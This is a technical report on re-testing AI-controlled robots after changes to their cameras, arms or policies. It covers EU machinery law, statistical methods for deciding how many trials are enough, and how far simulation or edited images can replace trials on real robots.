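A company's duties under the Machinery Regulation depend on what it does, because the regulation has no "integrator" category. A bare arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is normally "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration covering the requirements that apply at that stage. An integrator that adds the gripper, cameras and policy and sells the working cell under its own name is the manufacturer of that cell. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also the manufacturer of that cell.

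Under the Machinery Regulation, software counts as a safety component only if it performs a safety function and the machine could work without it. A policy that runs the robot doesn't fit that description, so when a company supplies only the policy, the integrator must still show that the whole machine is safe. If the supplier replaces a hosted model without warning, the integrator's evidence may be out of date before the integrator knows of the change.

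The company that operates the robot also has duties. A separate EU directive from 2009 requires employers to have certain work equipment inspected after events that could make it unsafe, including modifications and accidents. In practice, the operator is the first to know that somebody has knocked a camera or replaced a motor. But operators rarely have the training data or the detailed test results, so they cannot do the impact analysis alone.

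A contract should therefore require the operator to report changes, and the integrator to keep the record, do the analysis and state which tests to repeat. It should require the arm maker and the policy supplier to announce new versions in advance. It should also specify who pays for the trials, because an operator who has to pay for every reported change has a reason to report fewer.

### Approving changes in advance

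The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer lists the intended modifications, describes how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

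A robot maker could write a similar plan for the wrist camera. It might permit any camera of the same model, mounted within 2 mm and 1 degree of the original position, after a fixed calibration, a comparison of images and a set number of trials with a stated pass mark. If the robot failed, the operator would have to stop using the policy until an engineer found the cause.

European machinery law leaves room for this, because a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification. The manufacturer's safety measures must cover the machine's foreseeable lifetime, including planned physical and digital modifications. The main difference from the American scheme is that no outside body reviews the plan for most machines. A vague line in the manual about "future software updates" might therefore pass as planning, even though it doesn't specify a test.

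Such plans also work better for robots that do only a few tasks. A medical device usually has a narrow intended use, so its maker can specify tests that represent that use fairly well. A robot that accepts written instructions may attempt hundreds of tasks, and no short list of trials covers them all. The plans cover only changes that somebody decides to make, so wear and knocks need scheduled inspections or monitoring.

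### Lost performance without a new hazard

The legal tests concern danger to people, whereas a shifted camera usually shows up first as failed tasks. Suppose a cell's pick success rate falls from 95 to 60 percent. Every missed pick stays within the speed and force limits, so the safety functions work as designed. The rules on substantial modification do not apply, because no one has "carried out" a modification and no new guard is necessary.

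The risk may still have risen. Failures have gone from 50 to 400 per shift, and if one in ten leaves a part that somebody has to clear by hand, workers now enter the cell 40 times instead of 5. They may also get used to bypassing a gate that interrupts production so often. Employers still have a general duty to keep equipment safe, and manufacturers have one to correct machines that do not comply, but neither duty explicitly requires anyone to repeat the picking trials after a camera has moved.

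A robot that balances will fall if its policy performs badly enough, so lost performance is itself a hazard. The same holds when an arm carries something hot, sharp or heavy enough to injure a person if dropped.

### How strict the rules should be

Updates often repair faults, which is a good argument for light rules. If every new version required a full assessment, operators would run policies with known defects while they waited. Cost is another argument. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that ending duplicate assessments under two laws saves a typical small or medium-sized machinery company up to €600,000 in the first year. That is the association's own figure, and it is weak evidence of the cost of retesting after an update.

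Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues the opposite. It objects to the removal of machinery from the part of the AI Act that applied in full, because AI increasingly performs protective functions that once belonged to mechanical guards or human judgement, and its failure can injure or kill. The objection is strongest for AI in safety functions, where the stricter procedures of the Machinery Regulation still apply to self-evolving systems.

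Experiments on changed robots also support strict rules, because they suggest that people cannot reliably judge by eye which changes are minor. Swapping one arm for another of the same model looks like routine maintenance, yet Lee and colleagues' policy failed most of its trials after such a swap. If the person making a change decides whether it needs a test, they will miss cases like this one. That is a reason to require a record and a short functional test after every change to an item the policy depends on. It is a much weaker reason to require an outside assessment each time, since an assessor who read the paperwork for two identical arms would probably have found nothing wrong either.

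## How is a changed robot re-tested, and how many trials are enough?

Engineers re-test a changed robot in order of effort, from measurements that take minutes to repeated attempts at the real task. The measurements help locate a fault, but only the attempts show whether the robot still does its job. These attempts need far more repetitions than most teams run. If a robot succeeded 90 percent of the time before a change, showing that its success rate has dropped by no more than 5 percentage points takes about 445 trials in each of the old and new configurations.

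### From calibration to supervised tasks

The engineer first compares the joint zero positions, camera poses, gripper length and payload setting with the record of the qualified configuration. Some of these checks need a reference outside the arm, such as a fixed pin that the gripper should touch in a known pose, because the engineer can't detect a wrong joint zero from the joint readings alone.

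Next, with the policy switched off, the engineer replays the same recorded commands on the robot and in the simulator. Any difference in movement then comes from the robot or the simulator, not from the policy's decisions. A recording made on the same robot before the change is a better reference than the simulator, which may never have matched the robot exactly. Lee and colleagues used this kind of replay to compare two arms of the same model.

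The pattern of the error narrows the cause. A constant offset suggests a false joint zero or a wrong tool length, and a sag that grows as the arm stretches suggests an undeclared payload. Backlash produces a short pause whenever a joint reverses. If the movement is correct but always late by the same amount, the delay has changed. An error that appears only in fast movements points to a weak motor or a torque limit. In the office-drawer example from *Physical AI*, the simulated robot reproduced the approach but not the stall, so the engineers suspected the simulated drawer before the cameras or the grasp.

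In the third step, the engineer puts the arm in a recorded pose, places the same objects on marked spots, and compares the new images and other sensor readings with the old ones. The engineer then feeds both sets to the policy. If it chooses nearly the same action from each, the new camera probably isn't causing the problem. If the policy generates actions from random noise, this comparison needs the same noise both times or an average over several outputs.

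These comparisons need the time each sensor took its reading, not just the time the reading arrived, because the arrival time doesn't show exposure and transmission delays. *Physical AI* warns that a fresh force reading combined with an old image can describe a state that never existed.

The engineer then runs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the robot passed before the change. Some of these tests don't require the robot to move. Software-in-the-loop tests connect the robot's software to a simulated machine and can inject a lost message or an outdated position. Hardware-in-the-loop tests do the same with the robot's real control electronics, which exposes timing problems. Neither kind of test can reveal gripper friction, camera exposure or the machine's real stopping behaviour.

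Old sensor recordings are also useful in the test suite, but they can't show how a retrained policy would perform, because it would have chosen different actions and so received different images.

The robot attempts its tasks only after this, with a person at the stop button. It starts at reduced speed, moves on to full speed and the hardest conditions, and runs long enough to warm its motors. If the trials go badly, the earlier results show where to look for the cause.

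| Replayed commands | Readings in matched states | Most likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Movement differs | Same | Motors, gears, payload or joint control |
| Movement matches | Differ | Camera, lens, settings or image-processing code |
| Movement differs | Differ | Repair the arm first, because a misplaced arm also changes the images |
| Movement matches | Same | Contact with objects, or delays that appear only when the policy is running |

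The last row deserves attention because free-air replay never touches an object. Worn fingertips can pass all the measurements and still drop parts.

If the measurements show a mechanical fault, the operator should repair it before anyone retrains the policy. *Physical AI* points out that retraining after every deviation can teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. The policy would then depend on the fault, and repairing it later would change the robot again.

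### Boston Dynamics' release process for Spot

Boston Dynamics has described how it added a learned component to Spot's walking controller and tested it before sending it to customers. This was a software change on existing robots, but the order of testing was similar.

Spot's earlier controller used model predictive control, which predicts the robot's future states with a mathematical model and picks the action with the best predicted result. The robot ran dozens of these predictions in parallel in under a millisecond, each with a different pattern of steps. A hand-designed function then scored the results and selected one. Spot fell on average only once in hundreds of hours. However, the predictions used a lot of computing power, and adjusting the scoring function to fix one kind of fall risked causing others.

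The learned policy replaced this selection process, so Spot no longer has to run many predictive controllers at once. The policy handles the part of the walking strategy that engineers found hard to program, then passes its output to a model-based controller, which still does the part it handles well. The robot also inherits the model's limits, which restricts what the policy can do. Boston Dynamics says it is exploring other designs for that reason.

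The company trained the policy in over a million simulations with varied stairs, ground roughness and friction. It then tested the policy in increasingly difficult simulated scenarios, for example by lowering the friction step by step to find the slipperiest floor the robot could cross reliably. The new version had to do better in specific scenarios and no worse in hundreds of others that the existing controller already handled.

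After that, the policy ran on an internal fleet of Spots that walk around the clock. The fleet logs more than 2,000 robot-hours a week on stairs, on different floors and in simulated weather. When a robot fell and engineers could reproduce the fall in simulation, they added the scenario to the training set or the evaluation set. A scenario used for training no longer gives independent evidence that the policy works. Customers received the update after thousands of hours of simulated and real operation.

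Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but gives no new fall rate or pass marks. Measuring such an improvement takes a fleet. If Spot fell once every 300 hours, a week of fleet testing would produce about seven falls. Showing that a new version had halved that rate, with the same error limits as in the 445-trial example, would take roughly 11,000 hours with each version. The owner of two or three robots could not run such a test and has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence plus a much smaller local check.

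### What one success rate can show

If a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, its observed success rate is 90 percent, but its true rate could be several points higher or lower. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its two ends are the rates $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials. At the lower end, a result as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper end, a result as bad would be equally rare. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, even with few trials, because the method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve.

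For 63 successes in 70 trials, NVIDIA gives an interval of 80.5 to 95.9 percent for the success rate. With 1,030 trials at the same observed rate, the interval narrows to 88.0 to 91.8 percent. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty from 10 trials at about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time.

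A perfect score leaves doubt as well. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of the interval is still only 83.2 percent.

Many papers don't include enough information for this calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on. The papers also defined success differently. One required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, and another for half a second in simulation. An operator who wants to compare results from before and after a change has to define success first and use the same definition for both.

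### Showing that the changed robot is no worse

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to clear a changed robot. Suppose an arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials before a repair and in 15 of 20 after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two success counts, gives no significant difference (p ≈ 0.41), but the data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 38 percentage points in success rate. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a team can make passing easier by running fewer trials.

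A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. The engineer chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss the operator will accept, and treats the robot as having lost at least that much until the trials show otherwise:

$$H_0: p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} \ge \Delta, \qquad H_1: p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} < \Delta$$

Take a margin of 5 points, and suppose both configurations truly succeed 90 percent of the time. Using a bell-curve approximation, the number of trials for each configuration is

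$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 445$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a robot that has lost the full 5 points to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives a robot that has lost nothing an 80 percent chance of passing. With 445 trials in each configuration, the changed robot passes if it has at most seven fewer successes than before. At two minutes per trial, the 890 trials take about 30 hours.

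The number of trials needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A 10-point margin would require only about 111 trials per configuration. With the 5-point margin, the number rises to about 1,340 if the changed robot is truly 2 points worse, because the test must then distinguish a 2-point loss from a 5-point loss.

Often the old configuration no longer exists because the camera is broken or the gripper is worn out. The comparison then depends on stored results, so a short original test limits what later testing can show. If the robot succeeded in 90 percent of 70 trials before the change, the uncertainty in that figure alone adds 5.9 points to the possible loss. Even with unlimited new trials, the robot would have to beat its old score to pass a test that allows a 5-point loss. It is therefore best to run several hundred trials before anything changes.

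A robot is less likely to pass if it must pass a separate test on each task. An unaltered robot with an 80 percent chance of passing each of five tests passes all five only about a third of the time. Pooling the tasks avoids this but can hide a serious loss on one of them. *Physical AI* recommends setting the acceptance criteria beforehand and reporting results separately for each configuration, since a better fleet average can hide a decline on one version of a gripper.

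### Stopping a test early

Adding a few more trials after a disappointing result invalidates an ordinary significance test. Its 5 percent error limit holds only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the data once, after the last trial. Each further look raises the chance of a false positive. If a team looks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, the probability of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5 to about 14 percent.

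A sequential test is designed to allow for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* to compare two policies on success or failure. The engineer sets an overall error limit, such as 5 percent, and a maximum number of trials, such as 500. STEP spreads the limit evenly over the 500 possible stopping points, so each may add up to 0.01 percentage points of error.

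Before the trials begin, a computer works out how likely each pair of success counts would be at every stage if the two policies were equally good. It then marks as many of these count pairs as possible as stopping points without exceeding the error allowed up to that stage. After each pair of trials, the engineer looks up the current counts to see whether to conclude that the new policy is better, conclude that the old one is better, or continue the test. In simulations, Barnard's test, an ordinary test for comparing two success rates, exceeded the error limit when it was repeated as results came in, while STEP stayed within it.

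One of the hardware experiments used to evaluate STEP resembles a re-test, because it ran the same policy in two conditions. A two-armed robot tried to clean up a spill with either a familiar towel and mug or an unfamiliar pair. After 50 trials in each condition, the success rate was 80 percent with the familiar objects and 28 percent with the unfamiliar ones. STEP could have stopped after 8 to 13 trials, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen.

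Small differences take far more trials to detect. A VLA called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials when distracting objects were rare and in 59 of 100 when they were more common, and STEP could not reach a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if those were the true success rates, the test would have to allow up to about 500 trials to give a confident answer. A survey also titled *Physical AI* gives a similar number for an ordinary test, about 356 trials per policy to distinguish between success rates of 60 and 70 percent.

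A sequential test can reject a badly damaged configuration within an afternoon. But a test that ends without a decision isn't a pass, just as finding no significant difference between two configurations doesn't show that they perform equally well.

### Partial credit

A robot that drops a part just above the fixture and a robot that never moves both score zero on a success-or-failure test. Partial credit separates them by awarding points for stages such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing.

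It also reduces random variation. Let $x$ be a score between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$. *SHAPE* (2026) uses the fact that $x^2$ can't exceed $x$ in this range, which gives

$$\text{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - \mu^2 \le \mu(1-\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of a success-or-failure score with the same mean. If half the trials score 0.25 and half score 0.75, the variance is a quarter of what it would be if half scored 0 and half scored 1, so estimating the average to the same precision takes about a quarter as many trials.

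Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built a sequential test for such scores, called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X_n$$

Here $r$ is the score of each trial, and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one result counts. The method adjusts $\xi$ using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A test with a 5 percent error limit can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20, however many times the engineer has checked. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each pair of trials in which the new policy fully succeeds and the other completely fails multiplies $X$ by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row would be enough to stop the test.

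The comparison used existing recordings of five real tasks, with 50 trials per task for each of two policies, or 500 trials in all. N-SCORE, using partial credit, would have needed 286 of those trials, and STEP, using only success or failure, would have needed 376. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials per policy, while no success-or-failure method reached one within 50. No method reached a decision on the task of installing a bicycle brake rotor.

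Their experiments test whether one policy is *better* than another. Adding the margin Δ to the difference in scores turns the same formula into a non-inferiority test, but most of the savings then disappear. If two configurations both succeed 90 percent of the time and each trial is scored as success or failure, $X$ would take roughly 440 pairs on average to reach 20 with a 5-point margin, even with the best fixed $\xi$. Early stopping saves the most time when a robot has become much worse, and little when its performance hasn't changed.

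Partial credit also has a drawback, because a robot may gain points by grasping more reliably while finishing fewer tasks. An operator who needs finished parts should base the pass mark on finished parts and use the stage scores to find faults. For instance, if nearly every trial now fails at placing, the engineer can leave the grasp unchanged.

### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and come from the same conditions, but robot trials often break that assumption. A bin left untidy by one pick makes the next pick harder, and one badly placed lamp can affect every trial in a morning. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, runs a series of jobs without resetting the scene between them. It warns that counting those jobs as independent trials understates the uncertainty, and recommends treating each series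 as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs.

Correlation between trials can greatly reduce the information they provide. If trials come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.05, ten sessions of 45 trials are worth about 140 independent trials, not 450. Splitting the trials into more, shorter sessions helps, as does resetting the objects to randomly chosen positions.

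If both configurations are still available, the engineer should also alternate trials between them. Testing the old gripper in the morning and the new one in the afternoon would mix the effect of the gripper with that of warmer motors.

### Safety needs separate evidence

A robot can complete its task and still do something harmful. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a policy told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so and then added an orange. A scoring rule that checks only the bottles would record a success. A pick could also be scored as a success even if the arm hit a person's hand first. NVIDIA's platform therefore logs collisions, drops and wrong-object grasps separately from success.

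A robot can also avoid causing harm and still fail at its task. An arm that stops every time somebody breaks its light beam may miss half its picks, and an arm that never moves causes no collisions but picks nothing. The engineer therefore needs to define what counts as a harmful failure and count those failures separately from task successes.

Harmful failures should be rare, so the usual result of a test is zero. If the true rate is $q$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, that chance must be no more than 5 percent when $q = 0.001$:

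$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The robot needs about 3,000 trials without a harmful failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and the engineer must choose a plan before testing starts. A robot can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers change the policy after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

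Even this result may not be good enough. In a cell that makes 1,000 picks per shift, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one harmful failure every shift. Showing that the rate is no more than one a year, at 250 shifts a year, would take about 750,000 trials without a failure.

Operators can't run that many trials, so they rely on separate safety functions that they can test directly. An engineer can break the light beam while the arm is moving at full speed with a full payload, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. *Physical AI* also recommends cutting the network connection and halting the supervising program, to check that the robot's local controls still bring it to a safe state.

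These tests apply only to the hazards that the safety functions address. A speed limit does not stop a worn gripper from dropping a hot part, so that risk needs its own trials, a guard, or a tighter limit on what the robot may carry.

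## Can simulation or edited images replace trials on the real robot?

Simulated trials and edited images can replace some of the real trials after a change, but no current method replaces all of them. These substitutes work best for changes that appear in the camera image or that somebody has measured, and worst for hidden mechanical wear.

A simulator can show the effect of a change only if someone has modeled that change. Suppose wear gives an arm's elbow 1 degree of play, but the simulated elbow still has tight gears. The policy will succeed as often in simulation as it did before, however it performs on the robot. To simulate the wear, an engineer first has to measure it on the robot, and then needs real trials to check whether the simulated wear has the same effect as the real wear. A camera that has turned 3 degrees is easier to simulate, because calibration gives the new angle and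 the engineer can turn the simulated camera to match.

### Predicting success from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how often a policy will succeed in new conditions without using a simulator or running the robot in those conditions. The method starts with images from the beginning of normal attempts. An image-editing model makes four versions of each image by following a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table. A second model picks the most accurate version or rejects all four.

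The next step uses the policy's own representation of the image. Before it chooses an action, the policy's network converts each observation $o$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(o)$. The method compares this list with the lists for familiar images, and averages the distance to the $k$ nearest ones:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

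An image counts as unfamiliar if $s(o)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that stay below the threshold:

$$\hat R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edited images with } s(o) > \tau}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set from the policy's normal success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, $\tau$ is chosen so that about 35 of 100 normal images have distances above it. If 80 of 100 edited images then have distances above $\tau$, the predicted success rate is 20 percent. The unfamiliar images may not be the ones on which the policy fails, so the link between distance and failure needs testing.

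Majumdar and colleagues tested the method in more than 500 trials on a real arm, using two grasping policies that each succeeded about 65 percent of the time in normal conditions. They made twelve changes, one at a time: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person standing close, and a different table height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

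Some of this error comes from the small number of real trials. With about 20 per condition, chance alone would put a measured success rate roughly 9 percentage points from the true one. That could account for most of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's.

Table height mattered most. Changing it by a few centimetres cut success from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height change would do more harm, which is hard to guess because the training data included many object positions.

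The editing has visible flaws. Coloured light doesn't change the shadows, and an added object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. But when Majumdar and colleagues used real images from the changed scenes instead, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited ones. They had only a fifth as many real images, which made these predictions noisier, but much of the error probably still comes from using distance to predict failure. The method also uses only the first image of each attempt, so it can miss later problems, such as a poor grip.

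The predictions can also guide retraining. The team recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success. After retraining on them, one policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

A simulator's success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong for every policy. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 75 and 30 percent of real trials, and in 40, 45 and 10 percent of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, is 0.98 out of a possible 1, but the simulated rates are on average 30 percentage points too low.

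The simulator in this example also swaps the best two policies. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order, so it penalises this swap as much as a swap between two policies of very different quality. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that accounts for the size of the mistake, called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

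$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\,v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The MMRV is zero when the simulator ranks the policies perfectly. In the example, the swapped policies differ by 0.05, so the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.033.

Developers choosing between policies need a good ranking, but an operator whose robot has changed usually has one policy to check against a pass mark, so they need the actual success rate, or at least how far it has dropped.

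### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

SIMPLER (Li et al., 2024) places simulated objects and a simulated arm in front of a photograph of the real background. Li and colleagues adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects. For six policies on three kinds of task, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.92 and the MMRV averaged 0.056.

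The simulated success rates were less accurate. In a test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, real and simulated success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points on average. The difference was 27.2 points with neither the photograph nor the matched textures. It was 32.8 points with matched textures but no photograph, perhaps because the parts of the picture no longer looked consistent.

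SIMPLER doesn't suit most recent policies because they use a moving wrist camera, and a fixed photograph can't show what that camera would see. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rebuilding the scene in three dimensions from a two-to-five-minute video. The software represents the scene as many small coloured discs, which it can draw from any viewpoint, and extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

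In a comparison of four VLAs across six real scenes and their simulated copies, the correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 percent on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, but their real performance ranged from poor to good. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of performance in a particular workplace.

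PolaRiS tests a slightly modified copy of the policy that runs on the robot. Without extra training on simulated images, the policies' simulated scores were too unreliable to rank them. Jain and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This training is meant to make the policy less sensitive to small visual differences, so the fine-tuned copy might tolerate a changed camera better than the original does. Jain and colleagues write that PolaRiS does not entirely replace real tests.

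*RoboLab* avoids the extra training by testing policies trained only on real data. It ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots, though a random order would match about once in 24 times. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68. RoboArena's ratings are not success rates, so the comparison cannot show how far *RoboLab*'s success rates are from those on real robots.

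*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares the two more directly by testing five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, but every policy scored higher in simulation. Some benchmarks include both kinds of test. *RoboDojo* (2026), for example, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones.

### Using a video model as the simulator

A learned video model can replace the physics engine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model receives a starting image and the commanded arm positions, and generates what four cameras would see next. The policy chooses its next actions from these images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the task succeeded.

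The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. *SO-101 Bench* overestimated success rates, so an operator can't correct simulated scores with one standard adjustment.

A second experiment is closer to requalification because it tested one policy in several changed scenes. The video model correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would reduce success the most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table the least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, but the predicted rates were again too low.

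Video models can also reveal dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The Gemini Robotics Team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props. However, finding no dangerous behaviour in generated scenes does not show that the policy is safe.

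In generated videos, objects still sometimes appear from nowhere, and contact with small objects is unreliable. The open video model Ctrl-World did much worse than Veo in the tests by Jain and colleagues, with an MMRV of 0.22, so the result for Veo may not carry over to other models.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An operator can also use real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Their version, SureSim, starts with a large set of test situations and simulates all of them. It then picks some at random for real trials. If $Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score, the estimate is

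$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where the first $n$ situations have both a real and a simulated result, and the other $N$ have only a simulated one. The first term is the average simulated score, and the second is the correction.

In one experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato tried to pick up other objects and received partial credit for unfinished attempts. Across 60 objects, it averaged 0.246 on the real arm and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Its average simulated score across these and 700 further objects was about 0.175. Adding the difference as a correction gave a combined estimate of 0.233.

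Running more simulations makes the first term more precise, but the precision of the correction depends on the number of real trials. With very many simulations, the variance of the estimate approaches $\sigma^2_{Y-f}/n$, compared with $\sigma^2_Y/n$ for real trials alone. The variance of the differences is

$$\sigma^2_{Y-f} = \sigma^2_Y + \sigma^2_f - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same situations. If both kinds of score vary equally, this equals $2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2_Y$. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 80 percent, but a correlation of 0.6 cuts it by only 20 percent. Below 0.5, adding the simulations makes the estimate worse.

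The correlations for PolaRiS and Veo compare average scores across policies or conditions, whereas SureSim's correlation depends on the simulator predicting which individual situations one policy will handle well. A single simulated attempt often predicted the real outcome poorly, so Badithela and colleagues averaged many simulated attempts with slightly different starting positions for each real one. Their results with 60 real trials show how much the savings depend on this correlation.

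| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

A saving of 25 percent means that 60 real trials plus simulation gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 80 real trials alone. The saving is smaller than you would expect from the variances, because intervals that remain valid with few trials must also allow for the wide range of values the corrections can take.

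In the last row, π0 scored 0.983 on average, so there were almost no failures for the simulator to predict. This is a problem for requalification because a robot in service should succeed most of the time. A 25 percent saving would reduce the 445 trials per configuration in the earlier example to about 330, but the saving may be smaller for a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

### Camera, dynamics and body changes

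How much each method can contribute depends on what has changed.

| Method | Moved camera | Worn motor or gears, new load | New gripper or arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | Quick first estimate | No information | Effect of appearance only |
| Rebuilt scene | Useful once someone measures the new position | Depends on measured values | Good for reach, weaker for grip |
| Video model | Plausible but untested | Assumes the arm moves as in its training recordings | Needs recordings of the new body |
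| Simulated trials plus paired real ones | Valid, with some savings | Valid, but may save nothing | Valid, with uncertain savings |

After a camera is moved, the operator can take about 20 photographs from the new position and calculate their distance from familiar images, without needing an image editor. Majumdar and colleagues did not test a moved camera, but they did test a change in table height, which also alters the relation between camera, arm and objects. A large distance would be a good reason to remount the camera before running any trials, but with average errors of about 20 points, a small distance would not be enough to pass the robot.

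The evidence for using simulation is stronger for camera changes. Li and colleagues moved the camera in both SIMPLER and the real world, and success fell substantially in both, while new lighting and extra objects had smaller effects. *RoboLab* moved the wrist camera too, which the LIBERO-Plus tests left in place. On two simple simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 60 percent of trials with the wrist camera moved and 85 percent with the external camera moved. For π0, the figures were 10 and 50 percent. These results support the earlier concern about remounting a wrist camera, although nobody has checked them on a real arm.

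Image editing can't detect a worn gearbox or an object that has become heavier, because the first image looks the same as before and so the predicted success rate doesn't change. Physics simulators can represent both, but only with the right values. When Li and colleagues replaced SIMPLER's fitted joint stiffness and damping with two less accurate sets of values, the MMRV on a can-lifting task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 with one and 0.100 with the other. A simulator fitted before a motor wore out could have the same kind of error. PolaRiS uses the manufacturer's default values for the arm, so it would also miss the wear unless someone changed them.

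A new gripper changes appearance, reach and grip, and each needs a different test. Tests in SIMPLER, a simulator, correctly predicted one effect of appearance. The policy Octo-Base did much worse when the simulated arm had the wrong colours, and it was more sensitive to the change than another policy. To check this on the real robot, Li and colleagues wrapped the arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. Reach is easy to simulate from the new gripper's dimensions, but grip needs real trials because simulators model contact less well.

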